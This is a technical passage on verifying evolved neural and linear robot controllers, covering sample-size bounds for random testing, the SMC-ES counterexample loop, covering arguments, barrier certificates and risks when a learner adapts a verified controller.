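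A controller can have a good average score and still reach unsafe states in some runs. Training usually rewards the controller of a simulated walking robot for each step the robot stays upright, and researchers report the average total. Curcio and colleagues tested 25 such controllers from a public collection on random scenarios and found at least one run with a fall or another unsafe state for 19 of them.

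If the scenarios change often, a worst-case score depends heavily on whether the latest set happens to include a hard one. Worst-case scoring therefore works best with a set that stays fixed for many generations.

The one-step barrier condition can hold at two neighbouring test states and fail between them. One example uses the bare cart with its earlier barrier function, h = 0.35 − position − speed²/20, where h may fall by at most 10 percent per 0.02-second step. The controller is u = 80(0.30 − position) − 12 · speed, and the cart is at 0.20 m, moving outwards.

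| Speed | Command | h now | h after one step | Lowest permitted h | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 N | 0.1375 | 0.1250 | 0.1238 | holds |
| 1.0 m/s | −4 N | 0.1000 | 0.0885 | 0.0900 | fails |
| 1.5 m/s | −10 N | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0338 | holds |

As speed increases, the required braking rises steeply and then more slowly, while this controller's braking rises linearly. The controller therefore brakes hard enough at both ends of the speed range but too weakly in the middle. The cart still stops safely in this case, at about 0.315 m. But the safety guarantee requires the condition to hold throughout the range, and tests at 0.5 and 1.5 m/s would have wrongly suggested that it does.

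**States that only the learner reaches.** The search scores the winner on the states that the winner visits, but the learner then changes the parameters. If the learner raises k₁ from 4 to 6 to track faster and leaves k₂ at 2.36, the cart's top speed in a 1 m step rises from 1.0 to 1.36 m/s and its overshoot from 10 to 17.7 percent. An engineer can calculate what happens at the higher speed when the controller has only two gains, but a neural network's commands there may be arbitrary because no test of the winner scored them. Safety proofs have a similar weakness. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether Lyapunov methods' safety proofs remain valid under approximation and when the states that the system visits shift.

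### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an engineer fixes a controller and then tests it on N scenarios drawn independently at random. If it violates a constraint in a fraction p of all scenarios, one test is clean with probability 1 − p, and all N are clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A controller that fails in more than a fraction ε of scenarios therefore passes all N tests with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this chance of a false pass at or below δ, N has to satisfy

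(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For a failure probability of at most 1 percent at 99 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01 and N is 459. For 0.1 percent at the same confidence, N is 4,603. It would take about 507,000 clean tests to show that a controller falls less than once in 110,000 runs, the rate of the humanoid above.

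*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives a more general form of the same formula, which applies to any quantity a test measures, such as the overshoot. After 459 tests, the engineer can state with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios would produce a larger overshoot than the largest seen.

The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 tests are enough for a cart or a quadrotor. But the result is weaker because the bound allows some failures. A machine that fails in 1 percent of scenarios satisfies the bound, but if it meets 50 new scenarios a day, it fails every other day on average.

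The failures can also be concentrated in one kind of scenario. If one test scenario in 200 begins with the cart already moving, there is a 10 percent chance that the 459 tests include no moving starts. A controller that breaks the limit on every moving start would then pass. Its failure rate is 0.5 percent under the test distribution, so the bound is correct, but the rate will be far higher if moving starts are common in service.

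Hand-picked extremes and K-medoids representatives don't count towards N because they are not independent random draws. They are still useful for finding failures, so the program should run them in addition to the random tests.

### Why the winner's own score proves less

The formula requires the engineer to choose the controller before drawing the test scenarios, but an evolutionary search chooses the controller based on how well it did on those scenarios.

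If 10,000 candidates each violate a constraint in 1 percent of scenarios, and all are tested on the same 459 scenarios, each has a chance of just under 1 percent of passing every test. About 99 of them can therefore be expected to have a clean record. The search returns one of those, and its score does not distinguish it from a controller that never fails.

If the engineer lists all 10,000 candidates before drawing the scenarios, a simple correction works. The probability that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Each candidate's share of the risk therefore has to fall from δ to δ/10,000:

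N ≥ ln(δ/10,000) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and δ again at 0.01, this raises the required number of samples from 459 to 1,375. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would need 1,833 samples. Alamo and colleagues use this rule for finite families of controllers, such as those on a grid of gains.

The figure of 1,375 doesn't apply to an evolutionary search, because its list of candidates isn't fixed in advance. The first generation's results determine the candidates in the second, so a different set of scenarios would have led to different candidates. After a hundred generations on one set, the winner may reflect many chance features of that set, even though the program simulated only 10,000 controllers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning,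 where researchers repeatedly tune a model against one set of test data.

The union bound still holds if it counts every controller the search could return. That set is fixed before the first test, so the search's path through it doesn't matter. Two gains stored as 32-bit numbers allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, which raises N, the number of tests, to about 4,900, and the winner would have to pass all of them. Milano and colleagues stored their network in 1,368 bits, which raises N to about 95,000. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each raises it to 22 million.

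Testing on fresh scenarios takes less work. If the engineer freezes the winner and then draws 459 new random scenarios, the original formula applies in full, however many candidates the search tried. Dwork and colleagues developed a way to reuse one test set safely by limiting how much each check reveals about it. This is useful when data are scarce, but a simulator can generate new scenarios as needed.

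Revising a failed controller and testing it again brings back a milder form of the bias, because each attempt is another chance of a lucky pass. Alamo and colleagues therefore use new scenarios for every attempt and increase the number of tests each time. To establish with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 percent, one such schedule requires 511 clean tests on the first attempt, 649 on the second and 971 on the tenth. The confidence then holds for all attempts together.

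### When finitely many states are enough

A finite set of tests can cover an entire region if the margin can't change too quickly between them. Let m(x) be the smallest margin during a run that starts in state x, with the reference and the disturbances fixed. The function m has Lipschitz constant L if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y in the region, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The covering radius ρ of the tested states is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest tested one. Suppose every tested state xᵢ has a margin of at least Lρ. For any other state x, take the nearest tested state. Then

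m(x) ≥ m(xᵢ) − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ Lρ − Lρ = 0

so no run that starts in the region breaks the constraint. Unlike the sample-size formula, this leaves no failure probability.

The cart with k₂ = 2.76, which overshoots by 5 percent from rest, is a small example. Its starting position is fixed, and its starting speed ranges from 1 m/s away from the target to 1 m/s towards it. Runs from these two extremes and from rest peak at 1.054, 1.061 and 1.050 m, which leaves margins of 0.046, 0.039 and 0.050 m to the 1.10 m limit. The overshoot formula shows that L is at most 0.03 m per m/s here. Every speed in the range is within 0.5 m/s of a tested one, so the required margin is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 m. All three margins exceed this, so together the runs cover every speed in the range.

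The same covering argument fails for the controller with k₂ = 2.36, however closely the tests are spaced. Its margin from rest is zero, which is less than Lρ for any positive L and ρ. An exact penalty leads the search to this kind of controller, so using the argument requires tightening the limit in the fitness function first.

L is hard to find in practice, and a guarantee based on an estimated L is no stronger than the estimate. Comparing tested states gives only a lower bound on L, since the steepest stretch may lie between them. In the example, the largest slope between any two of the three runs is 0.011, while the true maximum is 0.027. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) accepts the largest observed slope as a good approximation if the data are spread evenly. Chakrabarty and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that such slopes underestimate L and that a common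 way of correcting them upwards is provably unreliable. Their own method fits a probability distribution to the slopes and uses its upper end, which gives a correct value only with high probability.

Some systems have no finite L. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves a covering guarantee for models with a known Lipschitz constant, but notes that the guarantee does not cover contact with a wall, because contact changes the motion abruptly. A cart that just misses a buffer and one that just hits it can start almost identically and end up in very different states. Even without contact, L can be large over a long run. If the distance between neighbouring runs grows by a factor of e every second, it is about 20 times as large after three seconds. One-step conditions avoid this growth because they cover only a single step, but they require a suitable barrier or Lyapunov function.

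The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of state variables. At ten points per dimension, a cart-pole needs 10⁴ states and a twelve-dimensional quadrotor needs 10¹². At a thousand simulated runs per second, the first would take ten seconds and the second almost 32 years. The larger grid is also less dense. If every variable runs from −1 to 1, the covering radius is 0.2 in four dimensions and 0.35 in twelve, so the quadrotor also needs a larger margin.

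Randomly chosen states do worse than a grid because they leave gaps. If the cart-pole's range is divided into the same 10⁴ cells, the union bound shows that about 138,000 random states are enough to put at least one in every cell with 99 percent confidence. The covering radius can then be twice that of the grid, since the only state in a cell may lie in its far corner. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind and concludes that random covering is practical only in low dimensions.

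Other recent analyses have the same problem. The method in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), the error bound for a one-step condition shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples for a cart-pole (d = 4) and 16,384 times as many for a quadrotor (d = 12).

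Choosing states more carefully helps, but only to a degree. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) used samples aimed at the hardest cases to estimate which states a robot arm can reach. These were more efficient than random samples, but accuracy still fell as the number of dimensions grew. For methods that use only the end states of random runs, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially in the worst case. It also shows that fewer samples are enough if neighbouring runs converge, which is another reason to favour a strongly stabilizing controller.

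Disturbances make complete coverage even harder. A 20-second run at 50 steps per second, with one random force per step, adds 1,000 dimensions to the scenario, too many for any grid to cover. The engineer can instead calculate the largest reduction in the margin that any permitted disturbance could cause, and require that much extra margin at every tested state. Without such a calculation, even tests at all 10⁴ of the cart-pole's states cover only the disturbance sequences that the program simulated.

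## Verifying the selected controller before use

An evolutionary search returns a controller that broke no constraint in its training scenarios. If new random tests then expose a failure, the engineer can add the failing scenario, or counterexample, to the training set and run the search again. Several recent systems repeat this cycle automatically until the tests find no more failures.

### The SMC-ES loop

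SMC-ES, which Curcio and colleagues presented in July 2026, combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking. Statistical model checking means testing on random scenarios until the results bound the failure probability at a stated confidence. The program works as follows:

1. It chooses a small set of training scenarios.
2. It runs the search on that set, with the augmented Lagrangian as fitness. It keeps the controller that breaks no constraint in any of the scenarios and has the highest worst-case reward. That reward becomes the controller's claimed minimum.
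3. It freezes the controller and tests it on new random scenarios. A scenario is a counterexample if the controller breaks a constraint or earns less than the claimed minimum, apart from a small tolerance.
4. If it finds counterexamples, it adds them to the training set, up to a fixed number, and returns to step 2.
5. If it finds none, it returns the controller and its claimed minimum.

Later searches refine the controller in smaller steps and stop as soon as it reaches the target reward without a violation. The loop needs a computing budget because it could keep finding counterexamples forever. If the budget runs out, the program returns no controller.

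The cart with k₁ = 4 and a 10 percent overshoot limit shows how the loop approaches a solution. Suppose its starting speed is equally likely to be anything from 1 m/s away from the target to 1 m/s towards it. The program runs 459 tests per attempt and keeps up to thirty counterexamples.

The first training set contains only a start from rest, so the search picks k₂ = 2.36. This controller breaks the limit at every other starting speed, and the program quickly collects thirty counterexamples. If the fastest start towards the target among them is 0.9 m/s, the second search raises k₂ to about 2.46. The new controller fails only at starting speeds above 0.9 m/s, which make up 5 percent of the range, and the tests find about 23 such starts.

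The third search raises k₂ almost to 2.48. Its controller fails only at speeds above the fastest tested so far, so it passes if none of the next 459 starts is faster. This has a one-half chance of happening, because the fastest of the 918 starts in this batch and the previous one is equally likely to be in either. A controller that passes at this point still fails in about 0.1 percent of scenarios on average, all at the edge of the range.

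### What the certificate states

The result of a successful test is a certificate with two numbers, ε and δ. With confidence of at least 1 − δ,

Pr(constraint violation or reward below the claimed minimum) ≤ ε

where the probability is over random scenarios. Curcio and colleagues set both numbers to 0.01. The certificate therefore gives 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a violation or a low reward.

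The certificate applies only if the scenarios in service follow the distribution used in the tests and the simulator matches the machine. It covers only runs of the tested length.

The controller must not change after testing. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* notes that compressing a network afterwards, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, voids the guarantee.

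Curcio and colleagues' certificate permits falls in up to 1 percent of scenarios, so it does not support their claim that their simulated humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". The range of initial states is also narrow, because the default settings start each run from the same upright pose with small random changes.

The verification procedure comes from Esposito, Leva and colleagues' *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (2025). It needs no more tests for a large system than for a small one. They applied it to a model with 1,276 equations and 190 state variables, and found designs with statistical guarantees within a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

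### Repeated attempts and the confidence level

SMC-ES uses the same δ in every verification attempt. Each new attempt adds to the risk that a controller passes by luck, but the proof of the certificate covers only the last attempt and so omits this added risk.

Suppose twenty controllers in a row each fail in slightly more than 1 percent of scenarios. Each has about a 1 percent chance of passing all 459 tests, so the chance that the loop ends with one of them is about 18 percent. The stated 99 percent confidence is therefore not justified for the loop as a whole.

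The large number of tests probably offsets the risk added by repeated attempts. According to Curcio and colleagues, a verified controller has to pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row, more than twice the 459 that the sample-size formula requires. A controller with a failure rate above 1 percent has less than a 0.0044 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. By the union bound, the total risk of accepting such a controller stays under 1 percent even after 231 attempts of 1,000 tests each. The paper does not make this argument, so anyone who reuses the method should set a minimum number of tests and a maximum number of attempts.

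Another solution is to make each attempt longer than the last. *Decomposition-Based Synthesis for Applying Divide-and-Conquer-Like Algorithmic Paradigms* (2022) does this in a tool that writes computer programs and tests them on random inputs. Attempt i uses 10,000 × i tests. If w is the chance that a program with an error rate above 0.1 percent passes 10,000 tests, its chance of passing attempt i is at most wⁱ. The total risk over any number of attempts is then at most

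w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w)

which is less than 0.00455 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the first attempt.

With ε = δ = 0.01, the same scheme would need 460 tests on the first attempt and 4,600 on the tenth. The schedule by Alamo and colleagues needs only 971 on the tenth, because its risk per attempt shrinks more slowly.

Alamo and colleagues also warn that a test that allows no failures can reject acceptable controllers. A controller that fails in 0.1 percent of scenarios easily meets a 1 percent requirement, but it has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 459 tests. Their formula for tests that allow m failures is

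N ≥ (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ))) / ε

With m = 5, a single attempt needs 1,640 tests, and the same controller passes more than 99 percent of the time. This is useful if occasional violations are tolerable. If every violation is serious, training on the counterexample, as SMC-ES does, makes more sense.

### Results on simulated robots

Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on walking robots from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated control tasks. They compared its verified minimum reward with the average rewards that ten reinforcement learning algorithms had achieved in other papers. The table also shows the results for each robot from their test of 25 public controllers.

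| Robot | SMC-ES, verified minimum | Verified minimum with noise | Best average in earlier papers | Public controllers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 | 0 of 4 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 | 1 of 7 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 | 1 of 7 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 | 4 of 7 |

On Humanoid, SMC-ES's verified minimum of 12,240 points is 3 percent above the best average, which is notable because a minimum is harder to achieve than an average. About 5,000 of those points are the usual bonus for staying upright. SMC-ES left this bonus out during training, treating staying upright as a constraint instead, and added it back for the comparison. On Ant, its verified minimum is more than a third below the best average.

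The public controllers had to meet only the safety requirement, not a minimum reward. A single unsafe run counts as a failure, so their results do not distinguish a robot that falls once in a thousand runs from one that falls in half of them.

For the column with noise, the team trained new controllers while adding random errors of about 1 percent to the sensor readings and motor commands. These controllers needed more search steps but fewer verification attempts. According to the researchers, this is because the noise already prepares the controller for situations that would otherwise appear as counterexamples.

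The Safety Gymnasium tasks reward robots for moving fast but also impose a speed limit. For all six tasks, SMC-ES produced verified controllers with no violations. In published results for the same tasks, eight constrained reinforcement learning algorithms averaged zero violations in only 2 of 48 cases.

In those two cases, the competing algorithms achieved slightly higher rewards than SMC-ES (6,621 against 6,288 for the humanoid and 3,025 against 2,956 for HalfCheetah). Their figures are averages without a guarantee. These algorithms are designed to keep violations below a permitted level, so they may have met that target without reaching zero violations.

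SMC-ES needs far more computing than its competitors. The Humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores. The researchers estimate that it would take about 10,900 hours, or 15 months, on a single core. The Hopper task took 7.5 hours, or about 2,900 on one core. The reinforcement learning algorithms needed 4 to 20 hours per task with one graphics processor.

Adding cores brings diminishing returns. In a HalfCheetah task, going from 128 to 1,024 cores cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02, a fourfold speedup with eight times as many cores. Much of the lost efficiency came from sending network weights between machines. Both follow-up papers avoid most of this traffic by sending random seeds, from which each machine reconstructs the parameter changes.

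### Enlarging the verified region

A certificate that covers only a small set of initial states can be easy to obtain but of little practical use. In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo extended the loop so that it also enlarges the region it verifies.

The starting region comes from a linear approximation of the robot's motion. Convex optimisation finds a linear controller together with an ellipsoid of states

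sᵀPs ≤ 1

where s is the state and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. Under this controller, the linear model never leaves the ellipsoid and never breaks a limit. The proof holds for the linear model but not necessarily for the real robot.

The program trains and verifies a neural controller on this region. It then lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid, adapts the controller, and verifies it again on the larger region. If the controller passes, the program moves on to the next axis. If no controller passes, it goes back to the last verified one and stops lengthening that axis. The program ends when it can't lengthen any axis further.

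The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and the cart-pole has four, so if the factors measure volume, which the method maximises, the average axis grew by about 57 percent in both cases.

A certificate for a large region also guarantees less about any particular part of it. The quadrotor's starting region is only 0.45 percent of the final one, so a controller could fail everywhere in the starting region and still satisfy a 1 percent bound over the final region. The researchers tested their controllers on the starting region separately and found no violations there either.

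The reinforcement learning controllers had higher violation rates on the larger regions. The rate for soft actor-critic (SAC) rose from 13.66 to 20.20 percent on the cart-pole and from 8.58 to 18.69 percent on the quadrotor. A version of SAC with Lagrange multipliers rose from 47.62 to 54.05 percent on the quadrotor. Only the evolutionary method trained on gradually larger regions, so this is again a comparison of complete training procedures.

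The team tested the evolved controllers on the physical cart, starting 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28 m from the target, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The controller trained with noise settled within 58 to 86 steps, or less than two seconds, while the one trained without noise took 699 to 1,000 steps. Both had passed the same kind of verification, which measured safety and reward in simulation but did not reveal this difference in settling time.

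The quadrotor flew through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage. The controller trained with noise had the smoothest flight and the smallest tracking error, with the fan on or off. The linear controller was slower and failed when the fan was on.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that a controller needs a larger verified region to work on a real machine, and they propose using the region's size to measure readiness. They base this on a comparison of controllers from the first and last stages. Both first-stage controllers passed verification in the training simulator, but neither completed the course in a more detailed simulator supplied by the quadrotor's manufacturer. However, last-stage controllers have also trained for longer. A fair test would give a controller the same extra training without enlarging its region.

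Training took 2.5 hours for the cart-pole and 14.3 hours for the quadrotor on up to 1,000 cores. With noise, the times were 1.5 and 31.5 hours. The reinforcement learning controllers took about 4 and 10 hours on a single high-end desktop processor.

### Very small networks

*Micro Neural Policies* (October 2026) applies the same method to networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons in each hidden layer. The team trained each size for control at 50 and 100 steps per second.

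It also tested residual controllers, which add a neural network's output to the command from a fixed linear controller. The linear controller is meant to supply most of the command, so the network only has to learn a correction. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed verification.

| Robot and frequency | Evolved network | Evolved residual | SAC with Lagrange multipliers | SAC residual |
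|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The evolved networks that failed were the smallest quadrotor networks: those with 2 neurons per layer at both frequencies, and with 4 at 50 Hz. Among those that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to estimate a good search direction for many parameters. Using more neurons than the task needs can therefore be a disadvantage.

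The SAC controllers had an easier test, because they only had to be safe in the starting region and did not have to reach a minimum reward. But they were trained with much less computing power. The evolutionary search took 1 to 4 hours for the cart-pole and sometimes more than 10 for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 cores. SAC ran for one million simulation steps, which took about 3 hours on one core.

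At full use of the cluster, a cart-pole network takes 1,000 to 4,000 core-hours, compared with 3 for SAC. The experiments therefore do not show that reinforcement learning would still fail with these small networks given the same computing budget and training counterexamples.

The small networks can run unchanged on a cheap microcontroller, so there is no need to compress them and lose the certificate. They occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and compute each command in at most 0.26 milliseconds, with 10 or 20 milliseconds between commands.

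### A verified controller that crashed

In simulation, the residual controllers looked like the best choice for the quadrotor. All five sizes passed at both frequencies. At 50 Hz, their average minimum reward was 456, compared with 320 for the plain evolved networks, and their verified regions were larger.

For the real flights, the team picked the verified controller of each type with the best combined score for minimum reward and region size. The plain evolved controller completed the waypoint course, but the evolved residual controller crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz. On the physical cart-pole, the residual controller oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and persistently at 100 Hz, while the plain controller was stable at both.

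*Micro Neural Policies* attributes the crash to the linear part of the residual controller, which the designers had calculated from an approximate model. Training changed only the network added to that part. In the manufacturer's simulator, where the model was more accurate, the residual controller did better than the plain one, which supports the idea that model mismatch caused the crash.

This explanation may be incomplete. In the August experiments, a linear controller designed in the same way completed the real course on its own when the fan was off. The crash may therefore have come from combining the linear controller with the network, for example because the network had learned corrections that suited only the simulated quadrotor. Flying the linear controller alone, and then adding the network's correction at reduced strength, would help distinguish these explanations.

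The training included random sensor and motor noise that averaged out to zero, but an error in the model does not average out. For example, the controller tuned to a 10 percent overshoot passes the simulated step every time with the normal cart but fails it every time with one that is 20 percent heavier. If the real cart is the heavier one, the real failure rate is 100 percent even though the simulated rate is zero, whatever values of ε and δ the certificate contains.

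An engineer can protect against known uncertainties by varying them in the test scenarios. If each test draws the cart's mass at random from 1 to 1.2 kg, the heavy carts become counterexamples and the search has to find a controller that handles them. The same method works for friction, motor strength and delays. This does not help with effects that nobody thought to include.

Testing in a second simulator can expose a controller that depends on peculiarities of the first. It did so for the first-stage quadrotor controllers, but it favoured the residual controller that later crashed. The size of the verified region did not predict the crash either, so here it was a poor guide for choosing between types of controller, though it may be a useful measure of progress within one type.

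Tests on the real machine avoid simulator error, and the sample-size formula also applies to them. With 20-second runs, 459 tests of the cart would take about two and a half hours, plus reset time. That is practical for a small cart on a rail but not for an aircraft. Twenty clean runs from random starts show only, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 21 percent.

### Proof for a whole region

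Other methods try to prove that a controller is safe in every state of a region, without allowing a small failure rate. They need more information about the system than simulated runs provide.

Model checking works on systems with a finite number of states. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state that can lead in one step to a state already in the set, until the set stops growing. If the final set contains no initial state, the system is safe.

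Suppose a controller has the modes Wait, Drive, Brake and Test, plus an error state. It starts in Wait and cycles through Drive and Brake back to Wait, and only Test has a step to the error state. The unsafe set is {Error, Test}, and the controller is safe because it cannot reach Test. If a mutation adds a step from Brake to Test, the set grows to include Brake, then Drive, then Wait. Since Wait is the initial mode, the mutated controller is unsafe.

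Greenwood and Song (2002), in *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies*, proposed model checking for spacecraft that evolve new controllers during a mission. Each candidate would be a finite-state machine, and only those that passed would run on the spacecraft. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, and model checkers had by then handled hundreds of thousands of states. The two-page proposal contains no experiments.

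Greenwood and Song argue that the result is certain because the finite-state machine describes every detail of the controller, but the machine does not describe the spacecraft. The check can prove that a controller never issues two conflicting commands. Proving that a cart stays within 0.35 m would also require a finite-state model of the cart's motion. If each state variable is divided into 100 intervals, such a model has 10⁸ states for a cart-pole and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor.

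The proposed method also discards unsafe candidates without using the counterexamples a model checker can supply, so the search gets only a yes-or-no safety score.

**Barrier certificates.** To prove that a barrier function's condition holds at every state in the safe set, an engineer needs equations of motion that include limits on the disturbances. A program can then check whole ranges of states at once, as in Verdier and Mazo's evolutionary search.

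Barrier functions can also be used to verify neural network controllers. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues trained one network as the controller and another as the barrier function, and included verification in the process. A successful proof covers every run that starts in the initial region, but it applies to the real system only as far as the equations describe that system accurately.

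The proof is hard to scale to larger systems because the program usually has to divide the region into many small cells and prove the condition for each. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the proof conditions into the training of certificates for systems with continuous random disturbances. It found valid certificates for examples with three to five state variables where a method from 2025 had found none. Even the largest of those examples has fewer than half as many state variables as a quadrotor.

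**Semidefinite programming** is a form of convex optimisation in which the unknowns are matrices. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it in 2020 to compute safe initial controllers for systems whose equations are partly unknown. Their method needs a Lipschitz constant L for the unknown part.

Take the one-variable system

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + f(xₜ)

where f is unknown but never larger than L|x|. With the controller u = −kx, the state shrinks at every step if

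|1.2 − k| + L < 1

For L = 0.3 and k = 0.6, the left side is 0.9, so the controller is stable for every f within the limit. If commands cannot exceed 0.6, the guarantee holds for states between −1 and 1, because the controller's commands stay within 0.6 there and the state never grows.

If the true L is 0.45, the left side becomes 1.05 and the state can grow. Since Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate L from data, their guarantee holds only with high probability, although the calculation is exact. The uncertainty comes from the estimate of L, whereas in statistical model checking it comes from the scenarios the tests missed.

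The method scales better to many variables than dividing the region into cells. The matrix that describes the safe ellipsoid has 10 independent entries for a cart-pole and 78 for a quadrotor. However, the method is limited to simple controllers and region shapes, and there may be no solution when L is large.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | a simulator and a scenario distribution | a limit on the failure probability, at a stated confidence | the number of tests does not depend on the number of variables |
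| Model checking | a finite-state model of everything the safety rule concerns | no failure in the model | linearly with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Barrier certificates | equations of motion and limits on disturbances | no failure from the proven region | three to five variables in the 2026 verification examples above |
| Semidefinite programming with estimated L | a partly known model and data about the rest | safety in an ellipsoid, if the estimate of L is high enough | to many variables, but with simple controllers and regions |

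Statistical model checking is the easiest of these methods to apply to a neural controller evolved in a simulator. A proof for a simpler controller can still be useful alongside it. The August system already starts from an ellipsoid with a proof for the linear model, and the accompanying linear controller could serve as a fallback near the target, but only if it has passed its own tests on the real machine.

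## Starting the learner from the evolved controller

After verification, the learner can begin adapting the controller to the real machine. The tests covered only the starting parameters θ₀, so every update produces an untested controller.

### How quickly a safe start can wear off

The cart with k₁ = 4 and a 10 percent overshoot limit shows what can happen. With an exact penalty, the search returns a controller that lies on the limit, with k₂ = 2.365. Suppose the learner then minimises the tracking cost alone. The cost is J = k₂/8 + 1/(2k₂), and its slope is

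dJ/dk₂ = 1/8 − 1/(2k₂²)

At k₂ = 2.365 the slope is 0.036, so less braking improves tracking. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts the slope from k₂, lowering it to 2.329. The tracking cost falls from 0.507 to 0.506, and the overshoot rises to 10.5 percent.

The table follows this learner from two starts, one on the limit and one with an overshoot of only 5 percent.

| Updates | k₂, start on the limit | Overshoot | k₂, start with margin | Overshoot |
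|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 | 10.0% | 2.76 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 10.5% | 2.70 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 2.21 | 12.4% | 2.49 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 2.15 | 13.5% | 2.37 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 2.12 | 14.1% | 2.30 | 11.0% |
| many | 2.00 | 16.3% | 2.00 | 16.3% |

The margin postpones the first violation to the ninth update but doesn't change where the learner ends up.

Learning can also make a controller safer, as it did in the 2022 action-governor simulation. But if the controller that tracks best violates the limit, as it does here, a learner that does not account for the limit will eventually cross it.

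### Exploration noise and the missing critic

Many learners add random noise to each command to compare the results of different commands. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 newton and changes 50 times a second, the cart's position when it reaches its peak has a standard deviation of about 3 cm. A controller that already takes the cart right to the limit will therefore break the limit in at least half of all 1 m steps, before the learner has changed any parameters.

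With k₂ = 2.76, the cart is outside the limit at the expected time of the peak in about 5 percent of steps. Halving the noise reduces that to about one step in 2,000.

The first updates can also go in the wrong direction. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward, and then change the controller in the direction that the critic rates higher. An evolutionary search does not need a critic because it scores whole runs, so it produces a good controller but no trained critic. If the critic starts with random weights, its first estimates are arbitrary, and so are the updates based on them.

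For the cart, the true slope of the tracking cost is 0.036. If an untrained critic estimates it as 1, one step of size 1 lowers k₂ to 1.36. The overshoot rises to 32 percent and the tracking cost to 0.537, so both safety and tracking get worse.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) notes that basic policy gradient methods are prone to catastrophically large updates. PPO was designed to prevent these by limiting how far each update can change the controller. The limit reduces the damage from a bad critic, but a series of small steps in the wrong direction can still ruin a good controller.

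### Would an evolved controller tolerate the changes?

Evolution strategies might help because they score the perturbed controllers θ + ηζ and θ − ηζ, and so favour parameters whose neighbours also score well.

Suppose the search perturbs k₂ with a standard deviation of 0.05 and uses a linear penalty with a weight of 1. It then settles at about k₂ = 2.40, where roughly a quarter of the perturbed controllers break the limit. The unperturbed controller overshoots by 9.5 percent, so the search has produced a small margin that no one specified. The learner's first step of size 1 takes the overshoot just past the 10 percent limit.

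In a large network, this tolerance of random changes offers even less protection against a learner's updates. A random change of length L to n parameters moves only about L/√n in any particular direction, which is 1 percent of L for 10,000 weights. A gradient step moves its full length in one direction, and at a binding constraint that direction leads out of the safe region. A network can therefore stay safe after random changes of length L but become unsafe after a much shorter gradient step.

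The tolerance is more useful if the learner makes random changes, as Song and colleagues' hill climber did on their walking robot, because its first trials resemble perturbations that the evolutionary search has already scored. But the learner keeps the best candidate from every batch, so the changes add up in whatever direction the reward favours.

### A handover procedure

The following steps reduce these risks. The numbers are for the cart and would have to be measured again for any other system.

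1. Leave a margin by tightening the limit in the search's fitness function, for instance to 5 percent. Verify the controller with the learner's exploration noise switched on.
2. Keep the controller fixed while the critic trains on its runs. Start the updates only when the critic correctly predicts the rewards of runs that it has not seen. It will still know little about commands that this controller never gives, which is another reason to begin with small steps.
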